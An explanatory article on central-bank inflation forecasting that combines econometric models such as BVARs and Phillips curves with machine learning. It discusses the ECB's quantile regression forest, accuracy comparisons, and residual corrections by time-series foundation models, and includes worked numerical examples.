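# Forecasting Inflation at Central Banks with Econometric and Machine-Learning Models Combined

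## How central banks forecast inflation and where machine learning enters

Central banks change interest rates to keep inflation close to a target, and a change in rates can take a year or more to work through to prices. A bank that waited for inflation to move would act too late, so it bases its decisions on forecasts. Staff economists prepare these with econometric models, whose equations come from economic theory or time-series statistics, and then adjust the results by hand. Some banks now add machine learning, which finds the shape of a relationship in the data without an economist specifying it first. A hybrid system uses both an econometric model and a machine-learning model to shape the inflation forecast that policymakers see.

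### A forecasting round

Central banks usually forecast the year-on-year inflation rate, which is the percentage change in the consumer price index over twelve months. Headline inflation covers the whole index, while core inflation leaves out energy and food, whose prices swing with oil markets and harvests. Respondents to the European Central Bank (ECB) *Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) for the third quarter expected headline inflation of 2.7% and core inflation of 2.4% in 2026.

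The ECB and the national central banks of the euro countries, together called the Eurosystem, run a forecasting round every quarter to produce a staff projection. This is the official forecast, also known as the baseline, which economists build from models and judgement. *The ESCB forecasting models*, by Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, describes the ECB's procedure. Staff start with the final numbers of the previous round, add the new data, and keep the old growth rates for the future. They then solve the model backwards for its residuals, the amounts by which each equation misses that path. Next they load new assumptions about oil prices, exchange rates, interest rates and foreign demand. The result, called "iteration zero", involves no manual changes to the residuals. The country desks start making adjustments after this step.

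Inflation forecasts depend heavily on those assumptions. *The Outlook for the Euro Area Economy* (Lane, 2026) reports that staff based the energy prices in the September 2026 baseline on futures prices over the ten working days to 19 August. If oil prices then differ from those assumed, the inflation forecast will be wrong even if every equation in the model is right.

A forecasting round involves three tasks, and a model that suits one may be useless for another. One task is the near-term forecast, which covers roughly the coming year. Under the procedure in the ECB's (2016) guide to the projections, national central banks forecast monthly inflation eleven months ahead, separately for energy, unprocessed food, processed food, industrial goods and services. They combine small statistical models with information the models lack, such as a coming change in a sales tax. The ECB then typically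 imposes this path on its main model for up to four quarters. A machine-learning tool that improved the near-term path would therefore feed quite directly into the official baseline.

The medium-term projection runs two to three years beyond the current year. Its inflation forecast has to be consistent with those for wages, output and interest rates, and staff have to be able to explain why inflation moves. Of the 24 European institutions that Angelini and colleagues surveyed in 2024, 18 build this baseline projection with a semi-structural model, a large system of estimated equations based partly on economic theory.

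In risk assessment, staff consider what could go wrong with the baseline. The ECB's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area* (June 2026) include alternative scenarios for the conflict in the Middle East, and by September staff had a milder, an adverse and a severe path for energy prices. The 2016 guide also describes a questionnaire in which staff estimate the probability of several risk events and judge whether each would raise or lower growth and inflation. Statistical models can contribute a density forecast, which gives probabilities for the whole range of outcomes.

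Economists change model forecasts by hand throughout the forecasting process, and these changes are called judgement. They can add an amount to an equation's residual, known as add-factoring, or fix a variable at a chosen path and solve the model for the rest. They base near-term changes mostly on monthly data and surveys, and longer-term changes on economic arguments about, for example, carbon pricing or a shortage of credit. Nobody knows exactly how large the judgement is. Angelini and colleagues report that no institution runs a purely model-based forecast, and many banks infer judgement from what remains after they have accounted for new data and assumptions, often labelling it "other".

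### The econometric models

Below, πₜ is inflation in month t, h is the forecast horizon in months, and ε and η are unpredictable shocks.

The simplest model has no coefficients. A random walk sets the forecast of πₜ₊ₕ equal to πₜ, so inflation next year will be what it is today. An autoregression uses several past values:

πₜ = c + φ₁πₜ₋₁ + … + φₚπₜ₋ₚ + εₜ

Its forecasts normally drift back to the historical average, at a speed that depends on the φs. The unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility (UC-SV), which the economists James Stock and Mark Watson proposed in 2007, splits inflation into a trend and noise:

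πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ,  τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

The variances of both shocks change over time, and the forecast at every horizon is the current estimate of the trend τₜ. When trend shocks are small, the model treats a jump in inflation mostly as noise and the forecast hardly changes, but when their estimated variance rises, the forecast follows the latest figures closely. All three models use only past inflation data, which makes them natural benchmarks for new models, but they cannot explain to policymakers why inflation is rising.

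Other models bring in more data. A factor model compresses a large panel of series xᵢₜ into a few common factors fₜ, then forecasts from those:

xᵢₜ = λᵢ′fₜ + eᵢₜ,  πₜ₊ₕ = α + β′fₜ + γπₜ + εₜ₊ₕ

It suits questions about what a broad set of monthly indicators implies for the next few months. A vector autoregression predicts a whole list of series yₜ from the past of all of them:

yₜ = v + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + A_L yₜ₋L + εₜ

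A vector autoregression with p series and L lags has p²L lag coefficients, so twenty series and twelve lags make 4,800 (Chen and Wang, 2026, *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*). A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) makes this many coefficients manageable by pulling them towards simple prior values, commonly those under which each series follows its own random walk. Economists use BVARs to answer conditional questions, such as where inflation would go if oil stayed at $100. With further assumptions that isolate a monetary policy shock, they can also trace how that shock spreads.

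The Phillips curve ties inflation to expected inflation πᵉ, slack in the economy and cost pressures z:

πₜ = πᵉₜ + κ(u* − uₜ) + γzₜ + εₜ

Here uₜ is unemployment and u* is its equilibrium rate, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment). The San Francisco Fed's *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?* explains that inflation should rise when unemployment is below that rate. Economists can use the equation to discuss what causes inflation to change, though they have to estimate u*.

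Structural policy models have many equations; the ECB's main one for the five largest euro economies covers supply, wages and prices, demand, finance and foreign trade. Some banks prefer a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives its equations from the behavior of households and firms that plan ahead. Either kind can address the question rate-setting committees care about most, which is how raising rates would affect inflation. Angelini and colleagues find time-series models better suited to the short term.

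### The machine-learning models

Nearly all the models above are linear, so a one-point rise in wage growth adds the same amount to inflation whether the economy is booming or in recession. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023), in *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models*, note that most of the Eurosystem's forecasting tools are linear, although theory suggests that inflation responds nonlinearly, since firms may change prices sooner and by proportionately more after a large shock than after a small one. Machine learning is attractive here because it can handle many predictors and fit nonlinear relationships.

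Penalised regression offers only the first. It is an ordinary linear regression that pays a price for large coefficients, choosing b to minimise

Σ(πₜ₊ₕ − xₜ′b)² + λ × penalty

Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks them all. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero and so drops those predictors. Ridge will be familiar to economists who have worked with BVARs, because it gives the same estimates as a Bayesian regression with a normal prior centred on zero.

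A regression tree sorts past months into groups by a series of thresholds. One group might hold the months in which oil had risen by over 20% and most firms expected to raise prices. The forecast is the average inflation that followed the past months in the same group as the current one. A tree can therefore never forecast inflation above the highest rate in its training data, which limits its use for early warning of a surge.

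A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the months, with a random subset of the predictors available at each split. The average is more stable than a single tree's forecast, but it still cannot exceed the highest inflation rate in the training data. Gradient boosting fits small trees in sequence, each to the errors left by those before it, and adds them up to produce the forecast. This forecast also stops responding to a predictor that moves beyond the range seen in training.

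Neural networks use curved functions instead of such steps. The simplest network's forecast is b + w′g(Wxₜ + c). It passes weighted sums of the predictors through a curved function g, then takes a weighted sum of the results. Larger networks stack many such layers. Time-series foundation models are large networks pretrained on many different series. They can forecast a new series from its recent history without re-estimating any parameters, which Chen and Wang call zero-shot forecasting.

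None of this answers the committee's question about raising rates. Chen and Wang argue that the established tools for hypothesis tests and structural analysis do not carry over directly to many of the newer models. In the forest that Lenza and colleagues built for the ECB, for example, the short-term interest rate is among the most informative predictors, but the link reflects the central bank's response to inflation, so reading it as the effect of policy would get the causation backwards.

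### Overfitting

A model overfits when it matches chance patterns in past data that will not recur. In the vector autoregression with twenty series and twelve lags, each equation has 240 lag coefficients and a constant. Twenty years of monthly data provide 240 observations, but the first twelve are needed for the lags, leaving 228. With more coefficients than observations, least squares can fit every remaining month exactly, including the noise, and the forecasts will be very poor. Priors, penalties, limits on tree size and averaging across trees all help prevent overfitting, but they also make the model miss some real patterns.

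Central banks have only a few hundred months of data for training machine-learning methods, which became known for their results on datasets with millions of examples. Those months contain less information than their number suggests, because consecutive year-on-year inflation rates share eleven of their twelve monthly price changes. Twenty-five years of data contain 300 monthly readings but only 25 non-overlapping annual rates, and perhaps one or two surges in inflation. If a decision tree learns that large energy shocks have disproportionately large effects, it may well have learned this from a single episode.

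A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* tested many estimates of the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it can sustain. Many looked useful for predicting inflation when tested in-sample with later estimates of the gap. That usefulness was "mostly illusory" in out-of-sample forecasts with the estimates available at the time. Overfitting and data revisions probably both contributed, since the test switched to out-of-sample forecasts and to earlier gap estimates at once. Models therefore need a backtest, which replays past forecast dates using only earlier data.

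### Why inflation is hard to forecast

The best-known result in this field is that Phillips-curve forecasts did not beat a naive rule, which predicts that inflation over the next year will equal inflation over the last year. In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) found this over fifteen years for a textbook model and two models similar to Stock and Watson's. The Federal Reserve Board's own forecasts did not beat the rule either. The forecasts predicted whether inflation would rise or fall about as well as a coin flip.

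US inflation was mostly calm during those fifteen years, and "no change" is a very good forecast when little happens, so the finding does not show that economics is useless for forecasting inflation. But it does set the standard for hybrid systems. If a hybrid system cannot beat a random walk, its complexity is not justified, however well it does against some weaker model.

Inflation also behaves differently from one period to another, so a relationship estimated in one may fail in the next. In *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) used boosted trees to forecast inflation from the distribution of individual UK price changes. Before 2020, a benchmark that used only past inflation was more accurate at every horizon from 1 to 24 months, but after 2020 the trees were more accurate at nearly every horizon.

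Euro area headline inflation rose through 2021 and 2022 and passed 10% in late 2022, after staff had repeatedly revised their projections upwards. According to the Cyprus Mail, some ECB policymakers openly questioned the bank's models, and the bank began looking at how artificial intelligence could improve its understanding of inflation. Most of the projects the newspaper describes involve gathering and sorting data, such as prices scraped from shop websites, rather than forecasting. But by March 2024, the ECB also had machine learning for macroeconomic modelling on its agenda.

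The surge in inflation explains the interest in machine learning but is a weaker justification for it, because a random forest trained on two decades of low inflation could not have forecast 10% inflation either.

### Error, RMSE and the RMSE ratio

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root, which brings the answer back to percentage points. The RMSE ratio divides a model's RMSE by the benchmark's, so that a value below 1 means the model is more accurate. Here is an invented case with three months:

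| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, % | 2.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | |
| Model's forecast | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | |
| Model's error | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| Benchmark's forecast | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 | |
| Benchmark's error | 0.3 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 |

The model's squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 1.00. Their mean is 0.35, and the square root of that is 0.59. Dividing by the benchmark's 0.75 gives a ratio of 0.79, so the model's error is 21% lower than the benchmark's.

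Nearly all of the model's score comes from month 3. If its forecast for that month had been 2.7 instead of 3.0, the ratio would have been 1.01, and the model would have lost the comparison overall despite being closer in two of the three months. The same thing happens in real evaluations, where a few months of 2022 can decide how models rank over twenty years.

### Four ways of joining the models

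Suppose a BVAR forecasts that inflation will be 3.0% one year from now and a machine-learning model forecasts 3.6%. A central bank can combine the two in four main ways.

The bank can run them side by side. The official number still comes from the established models and judgement, and the 3.6% is a cross-check that may prompt staff to look again. The ECB's forest fits this pattern. This design is the easiest to approve, but the machine-learning model's influence is hard to trace. Under ECB practice, when experts change the main model's results because of a separate model, the change counts as expert judgement, so a machine-learning forecast could move the baseline without a separate record of its effect.

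Machine learning can also correct the BVAR's forecast. The learned model predicts the BVAR's error, rather than inflation itself, using past errors and whatever predictors help to explain them. If the BVAR forecasts 3.0% inflation and the learned model predicts that this is 0.4 points too low, the joint forecast is 3.4%. This resembles add-factoring, except that an algorithm makes the adjustment instead of the country desk.

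A third design puts the learned function inside an economic equation. In the Phillips curve above, the term κ(u* − uₜ) makes inflation respond in proportion to slack. If a flexible function g(u* − uₜ), estimated from the data, replaces that term, a very tight labour market can raise inflation more than proportionally. The forecast can still be split into contributions from expectations, slack and costs.

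Finally, the bank can take a weighted average. With weights of 0.7 on the BVAR and 0.3 on the machine-learning model, the forecast is 0.7 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 3.6 = 3.18%. The bank can keep the weights fixed or update them as it observes new forecast errors. Chen, Gao and colleagues update theirs in real time, and the weight on their price-data forecast peaked in 2023.

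## Running a machine-learning model beside the staff projection

The ECB has run a quantile regression forest alongside its staff projection since the end of 2022. The forest gives staff a second inflation forecast, free of manual adjustments, and a range of likely outcomes to compare with their own projection. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank uses it. Michele Lenza and Joan Paredes, who co-wrote the paper, built the model with Inès Moutachaker of the French statistics office, Insee.

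### The algorithm

Each tree in a random forest sorts months into final groups called leaves. An ordinary random forest keeps only the average outcome in each leaf, while a quantile regression forest keeps all the outcomes, so it can also show how widely they varied. Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes describe the ECB's version in *Density forecasts of inflation*, in enough detail for another bank to build a very close equivalent.

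They make direct forecasts at horizons of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. For each horizon h, they pair the predictors in every past month with inflation over the following h months, and fit a forest to those pairs. (The alternative is to forecast one month ahead and feed each forecast back in to get the next.) The target is price growth over h months at an annual rate:

πʰₜ = (12/h) × [ln(Pₜ) − ln(Pₜ₋ₕ)]

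Here Pₜ is the price index, either headline or core.

The model has 60 predictors plus two lags of inflation. Seventeen of the 60 measure real activity, fourteen cover commodity prices, exchange rates and shipping costs, ten are financial series and eight are producer prices. Seven measure inflation expectations, including surveys of firms about their selling prices. Wages and interest-rate expectations have only two series each.

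The forest is grown in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of past months with replacement, so that some months appear several times and others not at all.
2. Pick a third of the predictors at random, about 20 of the 62. Among these, find the predictor and threshold that split the sample into the two groups with the most similar inflation outcomes inside each.
3. Split each group again in the same way, with a new random third of the predictors every time. Stop when a further split would leave fewer than ten observations in a leaf.
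4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 500 trees.

To make a forecast, staff run the latest data through every tree and look up which past months are in the leaf where the data end up. Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*, who built a similar forest at the Czech National Bank, write the result as

F(q) = Σᵢ wᵢ × 1(πᵢ ≤ q)

F(q) is the probability that inflation will be q or lower. The sum runs over all past months i, and the last term equals 1 if the inflation that followed month i was q or lower, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is large if month i often shares a leaf with the current month. In the standard method, each of the 500 trees has a weight of 1/500 and divides it equally among the past months in the same leaf as the current month.

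The 500 trees and the random third are default settings. Tuning them to forecast euro area inflation better would have given Lenza and Paredes another way to overfit. The minimum leaf size keeps the trees small. At the first forecast date in the backtest, with ten years of monthly data, a tree could have at most about a dozen leaves. By the end of 2022 the limit had risen to about three dozen.

Staff project the year-on-year rate, so the forest's output needs converting before anyone can compare the two:

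year-on-year forecast = (h/12) × π̂ʰₜ₊ₕ + [ln(Pₜ) − ln(Pₜ₊ₕ₋₁₂)]

The term in square brackets is price growth that has already happened. At a horizon of three months, it covers nine of the twelve monthly changes, and a one-point error in the forest's forecast of its own target moves the year-on-year forecast by only a quarter of a point. Any two reasonable methods will therefore give similar year-on-year forecasts at short horizons, so a close match between the forest and the staff is less impressive than it looks on a chart.

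### Reading risk from the band

ECB staff use a band that runs from the forest's 16th percentile to its 84th. The model gives a 68% probability that inflation will fall inside the band, 16% that it will fall below and 16% that it will fall above. If the staff projection is low in the band or under it, the forest indicates an upside risk, meaning that inflation is likely to be higher than projected. A projection near the top indicates a downside risk. The further the projection is from the middle of the band, the larger the risk.

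Here is an invented example for core inflation six months ahead. To keep it short, the past months have only seven different outcomes, already converted to year-on-year rates.

| Core inflation that followed, % | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Running total | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

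Each percentile is the first outcome at which the running total reaches the required level. The total reaches 0.16 at 1.9%, 0.50 at 2.4% and 0.84 at 2.9%, so the band runs from 1.9% to 2.9%, with a median of 2.4%.

Suppose the staff projection is 2.0%, which is inside the band but near the bottom, 0.4 points below the median. Outcomes above 2.0% have a total weight of 0.82, so the forest gives an 82% probability that inflation will exceed the projection, a clear upside risk. A projection of 2.4% would give no signal, and one of 1.8% would raise the probability to 94%.

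The weights also show which past months contribute most to a signal, so staff can check whether those months resemble the present. If most of the weight above 2.9% came from 2022, when energy prices were soaring, an economist might reasonably discount the signal in a year of stable energy prices.

The band is least reliable at the start of a surge in inflation. Like any forest's forecast, it cannot extend above the highest inflation rate in the training data. Blaha and colleagues plotted a band from the 5th to the 95th percentile for Czech inflation six months ahead, and actual inflation rose above it in the surge of 2021–2023. They also note that the median forecast tends to be too low when the economy enters a period of high inflation not represented in the training data. A staff projection that is also too low may then appear to be in the middle of the band, and the comparison will give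 no warning when the risk is greatest. The band widens once the surge months enter the training data.

Policymakers at the ECB see this output. *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025) reproduces a slide from an October 2024 speech by Philip Lane, a member of the bank's Executive Board. The slide shows the forest's mean and median forecasts from 17 October alongside the September staff projection, results from a survey of private forecasters, and market prices for inflation.

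According to Arce and colleagues, the ECB has used the forest to help produce the short-term inflation forecast as well as to cross-check it. Some of the model's signal may therefore already be in the staff projection it is compared with. A bank that wants an independent check should save the model's forecast and a staff forecast made before the economists have seen the model's result. Otherwise, the two forecasts might agree either because both methods independently reached similar results or because one influenced the other.

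### Accuracy against the staff projection

Lenza and colleagues compared the forest's median forecast with the published Eurosystem projections from March 2002 to December 2022. They re-estimated the forest every quarter and tried to use the same data cut-off date as the staff. *Density forecasts of inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2024), a version of the paper for Insee, adds an autoregression and a small BVAR that includes consumer prices, unemployment, interest rates, raw-material prices and the money supply. The table gives each RMSE in percentage points and its ratio to the RMSE of the staff projection.

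| | Forest | Staff | Ratio, forest to staff | Random walk | Autoregression | BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline, 3 months | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.23 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Headline, 6 months | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| Headline, 9 months | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.04 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| Headline, 12 months | 1.97 | 1.65 | 1.19 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Core, 3 months | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
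| Core, 6 months | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Core, 9 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.10 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Core, 12 months | 0.82 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

The forest does best on core inflation up to six months ahead, where its error is slightly smaller than the staff's and at least 20% smaller than that of a random walk, which assumes inflation will not change. At twelve months, its forecasts of both headline and core inflation are less accurate than those of the staff, the random walk and the autoregression.

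For headline inflation at three months, the forest's RMSE is 23% higher than the staff's, so Lenza and colleagues are generous in describing the two as generally comparable at short horizons. The staff have an advantage in this case because they know about events that are not yet in the data.

The forest's advantage over the staff on core inflation is too small to show that it forecasts better. At six months the advantage is 0.02 percentage points, over roughly eighty quarterly forecasts whose periods overlap, and the paper includes no significance test for it. The forest also used revised data, while the staff had only the figures available at the time. This may not matter much, since Lenza and colleagues point out that many of the predictors are published promptly and never revised, but even a small effect could erase a 0.02-point advantage.

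The BVAR column gives the weakest support for the forest. The BVAR, a linear model with a handful of variables, comes within 0.03 points of the forest in every row. The forest's probability forecasts were also about as accurate as those of a large combination of linear models, and slightly better for core inflation. The case for running the forest therefore depends on whether it errs at different times from the linear models. Some evidence suggests that it does. It was less accurate than the linear combination around the financial crisis of 2007–2009, and more accurate in the low-inflation years before the pandemic.

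Lenza and colleagues trained a forest on 68 French series and compared its one-month-ahead forecasts with Insee's estimates for the current month. The forest's RMSE was about seven times as large, at 1.67 against 0.24. The forest reacted late to the rise in inflation after the invasion of Ukraine and missed the slowdown that began in May 2023. Insee's economists had much fresher information, since they make their estimates around the middle of the month, with early figures for energy and food prices. A central bank's near-term forecasters have the same kind of information, so a forest fed only with monthly series is unlikely to improve on their forecast for next month.

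### The live record

A backtest can make a model look more accurate than it is, because the model's developers already know how the period turned out. Forecasts that a bank saved before the outcome was known do not have this problem. Arce and colleagues published such forecasts for core inflation in the four quarters of 2025.

In the second and fourth quarters, the forest's band was mostly or entirely above the staff projection, which signalled an upside risk. Core inflation then came in 0.2 percentage points above the projection in both quarters. In the other two quarters, the projection was closer to the middle of the band, and the outcome was closer to the projection. The band narrowed as new data arrived, but the outcomes generally still fell inside it.

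This is encouraging, but four quarters are very little evidence. Picking two of the four at random would have identified both overshoots one time in six. The overshoots were also ordinary in size, given that the staff's RMSE for core inflation three months ahead was 0.22 points in the backtest. Staff errors often persist from one quarter to the next, so the second success may not be independent of the first.

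The timing favours the forest as well. The forest produced forecasts for the first quarter of 2025 on 17 October, 29 November and 28 January. Staff make one projection per quarter, using information from around the second of those dates. The January forecast therefore had about two more months of data than the staff projection, so a fair test would use only the November forecast.

The chart also shows no other model. If a simple autoregression had also been above the projection in the second and fourth quarters, the forest would have added nothing to it. The developers chose which forecasts to show and judged afterwards which ones counted as signals. They may have chosen fairly, but a bank that wants a convincing record should write down in advance how far the projection must be from the median to count as a warning, and publish every case, including false alarms.

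Building such a record would take years. Guessing at random would give the correct direction of the staff's error in at least 15 of 20 independent warnings only about 2% of the time. At two warnings a year, as in 2025, collecting 20 would take ten years.

The record for the years before 2025 adds a little evidence. Arce and colleagues write that the forest detected emerging inflation risks in real time after the pandemic, when conflicting indicators made traditional models hard to use. For details they refer to the 2025 version of the forest paper in the *European Economic Review*, which studies the risk signals from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the fourth quarter of 2024. Their own account gives no error figures or count of false alarms for those nine quarters. Adding 2025 brings the total to only thirteen quarters, all after inflation had already surged, so the forest's ability to warn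 of a surge has not yet been tested live.

### Judgement and non-linearity

Lenza and colleagues, who developed the forest, also used it to study the staff projections. They argue that the projections contain a mild non-linearity, probably because of expert judgement. If they are right, economists who raise a forecast by hand are doing informally what the forest does with its thresholds.

Lenza and colleagues built a linear reference forecast by averaging 500 BVARs, each with inflation and four randomly chosen indicators. They subtracted it from the staff projection and from the forest's median forecast to measure roughly how far each departs from linearity. The correlation between the two differences was about 0.4 at three and six months, and about 0.3 at nine and twelve. Since the Eurosystem's models are mostly linear, Lenza and colleagues concluded that the non-linearity in the staff projection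 comes from judgement.

Subtracting L removes the months of known price growth that all three year-on-year forecasts share, but it also puts L's errors into both gaps. If L is 0.5 points too high one quarter by chance, both gaps fall by 0.5 points, even though there is nothing unusual about the staff's or the forest's forecast.

A little algebra shows how much correlation this can create. Let all three forecasts equal a common value c plus an independent deviation:

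S = c + s,  F = c + f,  L = c + l

The gaps are then s − l and f − l, and their correlation is

Var(l) / √{[Var(s) + Var(l)] × [Var(f) + Var(l)]}

If the three deviations have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5, even though the staff and the forest share nothing beyond c. If s and f have equal variance, the correlation is 0.4 when l has two-thirds as much variance and 0.3 when it has three-sevenths as much. A shared reference alone could therefore produce correlations as high as those Lenza and colleagues found.

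This does not prove that staff judgement is linear. The deviations in real forecasts are unlikely to be independent, and some of the correlation could come from a non-linearity captured by both the staff and the forest. But the correlation cannot be used to distinguish that explanation from the more mundane one.

The gap F − L also reflects differences in information, not only in the shape of the relationships, because the forest can use all 60 predictors while each BVAR contains only four of them. The staff's gap reflects oil futures, announced tax changes and the results of other linear models. In the years of low inflation before the pandemic, the forest adapted much faster than the BVARs. Any forecaster who lowered their forecasts faster than the BVARs would have produced a gap with the same sign as the forest's, whether or not they believed in thresholds.

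A better test would isolate the non-linear part of the forest's forecast. Researchers could regress the forecast linearly on the same predictors and keep the residual. They could then check whether this residual moves with the changes that staff make between "iteration zero", the path before new manual adjustments, and the final projection. This would avoid the shared reference and use a closer measure of judgement, though it would still miss judgement from earlier rounds, which iteration zero already includes. The test would also have to use projections from before the end of 2022, because staff have seen the forest's results since then and may have moved their projections towards them.

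Arce and colleagues suggest that models of this kind may reduce the need for expert judgement, especially where economists use it to make up for the limits of traditional models. This would follow if judgement mainly supplied a non-linearity that those models lack, because the forest could supply it instead and leave a record of how it did so. But the evidence for that premise is weak. Judgement also brings in tax changes, government budgets and wars, none of which the forest can take into account until they affect its predictors. At twelve months the staff's RMSE for headline inflation was 16% lower than the forest's. The table cannot show how much of that advantage came from judgement, but a bank should find out before cutting back on judgement.

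Claims that a model can match a central bank's economists may not be about inflation. *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture by the Czech National Bank's governor at Kyoto University, is about output. The Czech statistics office publishes GDP with a delay of about 70 days, so economists produce a nowcast, an estimate for a quarter that has no official figure yet. A model can match staff nowcasts without machine learning. Rusnák (2013), in *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, tested a factor model on the data available at each date from 2005 to 2012 and found it about as accurate as the Czech National Bank's own judgement-based nowcasts.

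## Adding a learned correction to a vector autoregression

The ECB's forest produces a separate forecast, and economists decide how much to rely on it. A residual correction instead adds the learned model's output directly to the econometric forecast. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) propose a version that a bank could add to a BVAR it already runs. Despite the paper's title, the learned model is a time-series foundation model, pretrained on numbers rather than text.

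### The three steps

Let yₜ be inflation in month t and h the horizon in months. The first step is to fit the BVAR to all data up to month t, forecast with it, and compute its residuals r, the gaps between past inflation and the model's fitted values:

bₜ₊ₕ = E[yₜ₊ₕ | data up to month t],  rₛ = yₛ − bₛ for s = 1, …, t

The foundation model then takes the history of residuals as its input and forecasts the next ones:

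cₜ₊ₕ = E[rₜ₊ₕ | r₁, …, rₜ]

Finally, the two forecasts are added:

hybrid forecast = bₜ₊ₕ + cₜ₊ₕ

In this invented example, inflation has been running ahead of the BVAR for four months.

| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, % | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| BVAR's fitted value | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The BVAR forecasts 2.7% inflation for May, and the foundation model forecasts a residual of 0.4 points, so the hybrid forecast is 3.1%. The correction reduces the error from 0.5 points to 0.1 if inflation turns out to be 3.2%, but increases it from 0.1 points to 0.5 if inflation turns out to be 2.6%.

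The correction helps in any month when inflation ends up on its side of the midpoint, here above 2.9%. Over many months, with e for the BVAR's actual error and c for the correction, the hybrid has the lower mean squared error if

average of (e × c) > ½ × average of c²

In other words, the BVAR's errors have to be, on average, more than half as large as the corrections and in the same direction. A bank can check this from its own saved forecasts before it applies a correction to the baseline.

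### How a foundation model forecasts without retraining

A language model works on words from a fixed vocabulary, but inflation data have no such vocabulary, so a time-series model first has to convert the numbers into tokens, the units it processes. It starts by rescaling the series, usually by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. The four residuals above have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.16, so they become −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26.

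Amazon's original Chronos model sorts the rescaled values into bins. With four bins of width 1 between −2 and 2, the residuals become the tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4. In practice the bins are much finer. Forecasting then resembles predicting the next word, because the model gives a probability for each bin. The software converts the result back to percentage points. Salesforce's Moirai and Google's TimesFM use patches, which are short runs of consecutive values. With a patch length of two, the residuals form the patches (0.1, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.5).

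The model multiplies each patch by matrices of fixed parameters to get three vectors, called the query q, the key k and the value v. Koyuncu, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing BISTRO*, set out the next step, known as attention. The weight of patch j in the new representation of patch i is

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ′kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ′kₗ)

and the new representation is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. If three patches have products qᵢ′kⱼ of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A vector autoregression gives last month's inflation the same coefficient whatever the data look like. Attention weights depend on the data, so a run of rising residuals can get a different treatment from a flat one even though no parameter has changed.

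Developers set the parameters during pretraining by hiding the ends of many series and adjusting the parameters until the model predicts the hidden values well. Moirai's training data contain 27 billion observations, mostly from energy, transport and climate; Koyuncu and colleagues put the economic and financial share at roughly 0.1%. In a zero-shot forecast, the residuals are only an input and do not change the parameters, although Carriero and colleagues describe their second step as both training and zero-shot forecasting.

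They also trained Moirai and TimesFM further on the US data as stand-alone forecasters. This took about ten hours per model and improved accuracy only marginally. When they let all of Moirai's parameters change, the model overfitted badly.

### Accuracy across 120 series

Carriero and colleagues used 120 monthly US series covering output, jobs, housing, money, interest rates, share prices, and consumer and producer prices. They fitted a BVAR with six lags to data from 1960 to 1984, forecast the next twelve months, added a month of data, and repeated this until the end of the sample. Their main results cover 1985 to 2019. The benchmark was an autoregression with one lag.

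The table gives the median RMSE ratio across the 120 series, with the ratio for the worst series in brackets.

| | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.983 (1.158) | 0.970 (1.089) | 0.991 (1.106) | 0.999 (1.162) |
| Moirai | 0.999 (1.436) | 0.978 (1.158) | 0.991 (1.159) | 1.001 (1.324) |
| BVAR corrected by Moirai | 0.973 (1.139) | 0.960 (1.095) | 0.983 (1.102) | 0.998 (1.164) |
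| TimesFM | 1.014 (1.482) | 0.980 (1.318) | 0.990 (1.629) | 1.001 (1.440) |
| BVAR corrected by TimesFM | 0.980 (1.150) | 0.956 (1.105) | 0.984 (1.119) | 0.999 (1.174) |
| Factor model | 0.965 (1.103) | 0.980 (1.183) | 0.992 (1.105) | 0.999 (1.125) |
| Chronos | 0.961 (1.086) | 0.966 (1.068) | 0.980 (1.097) | 0.993 (1.083) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 (1.068) | 0.961 (1.063) | 0.978 (1.117) | 0.995 (1.189) |
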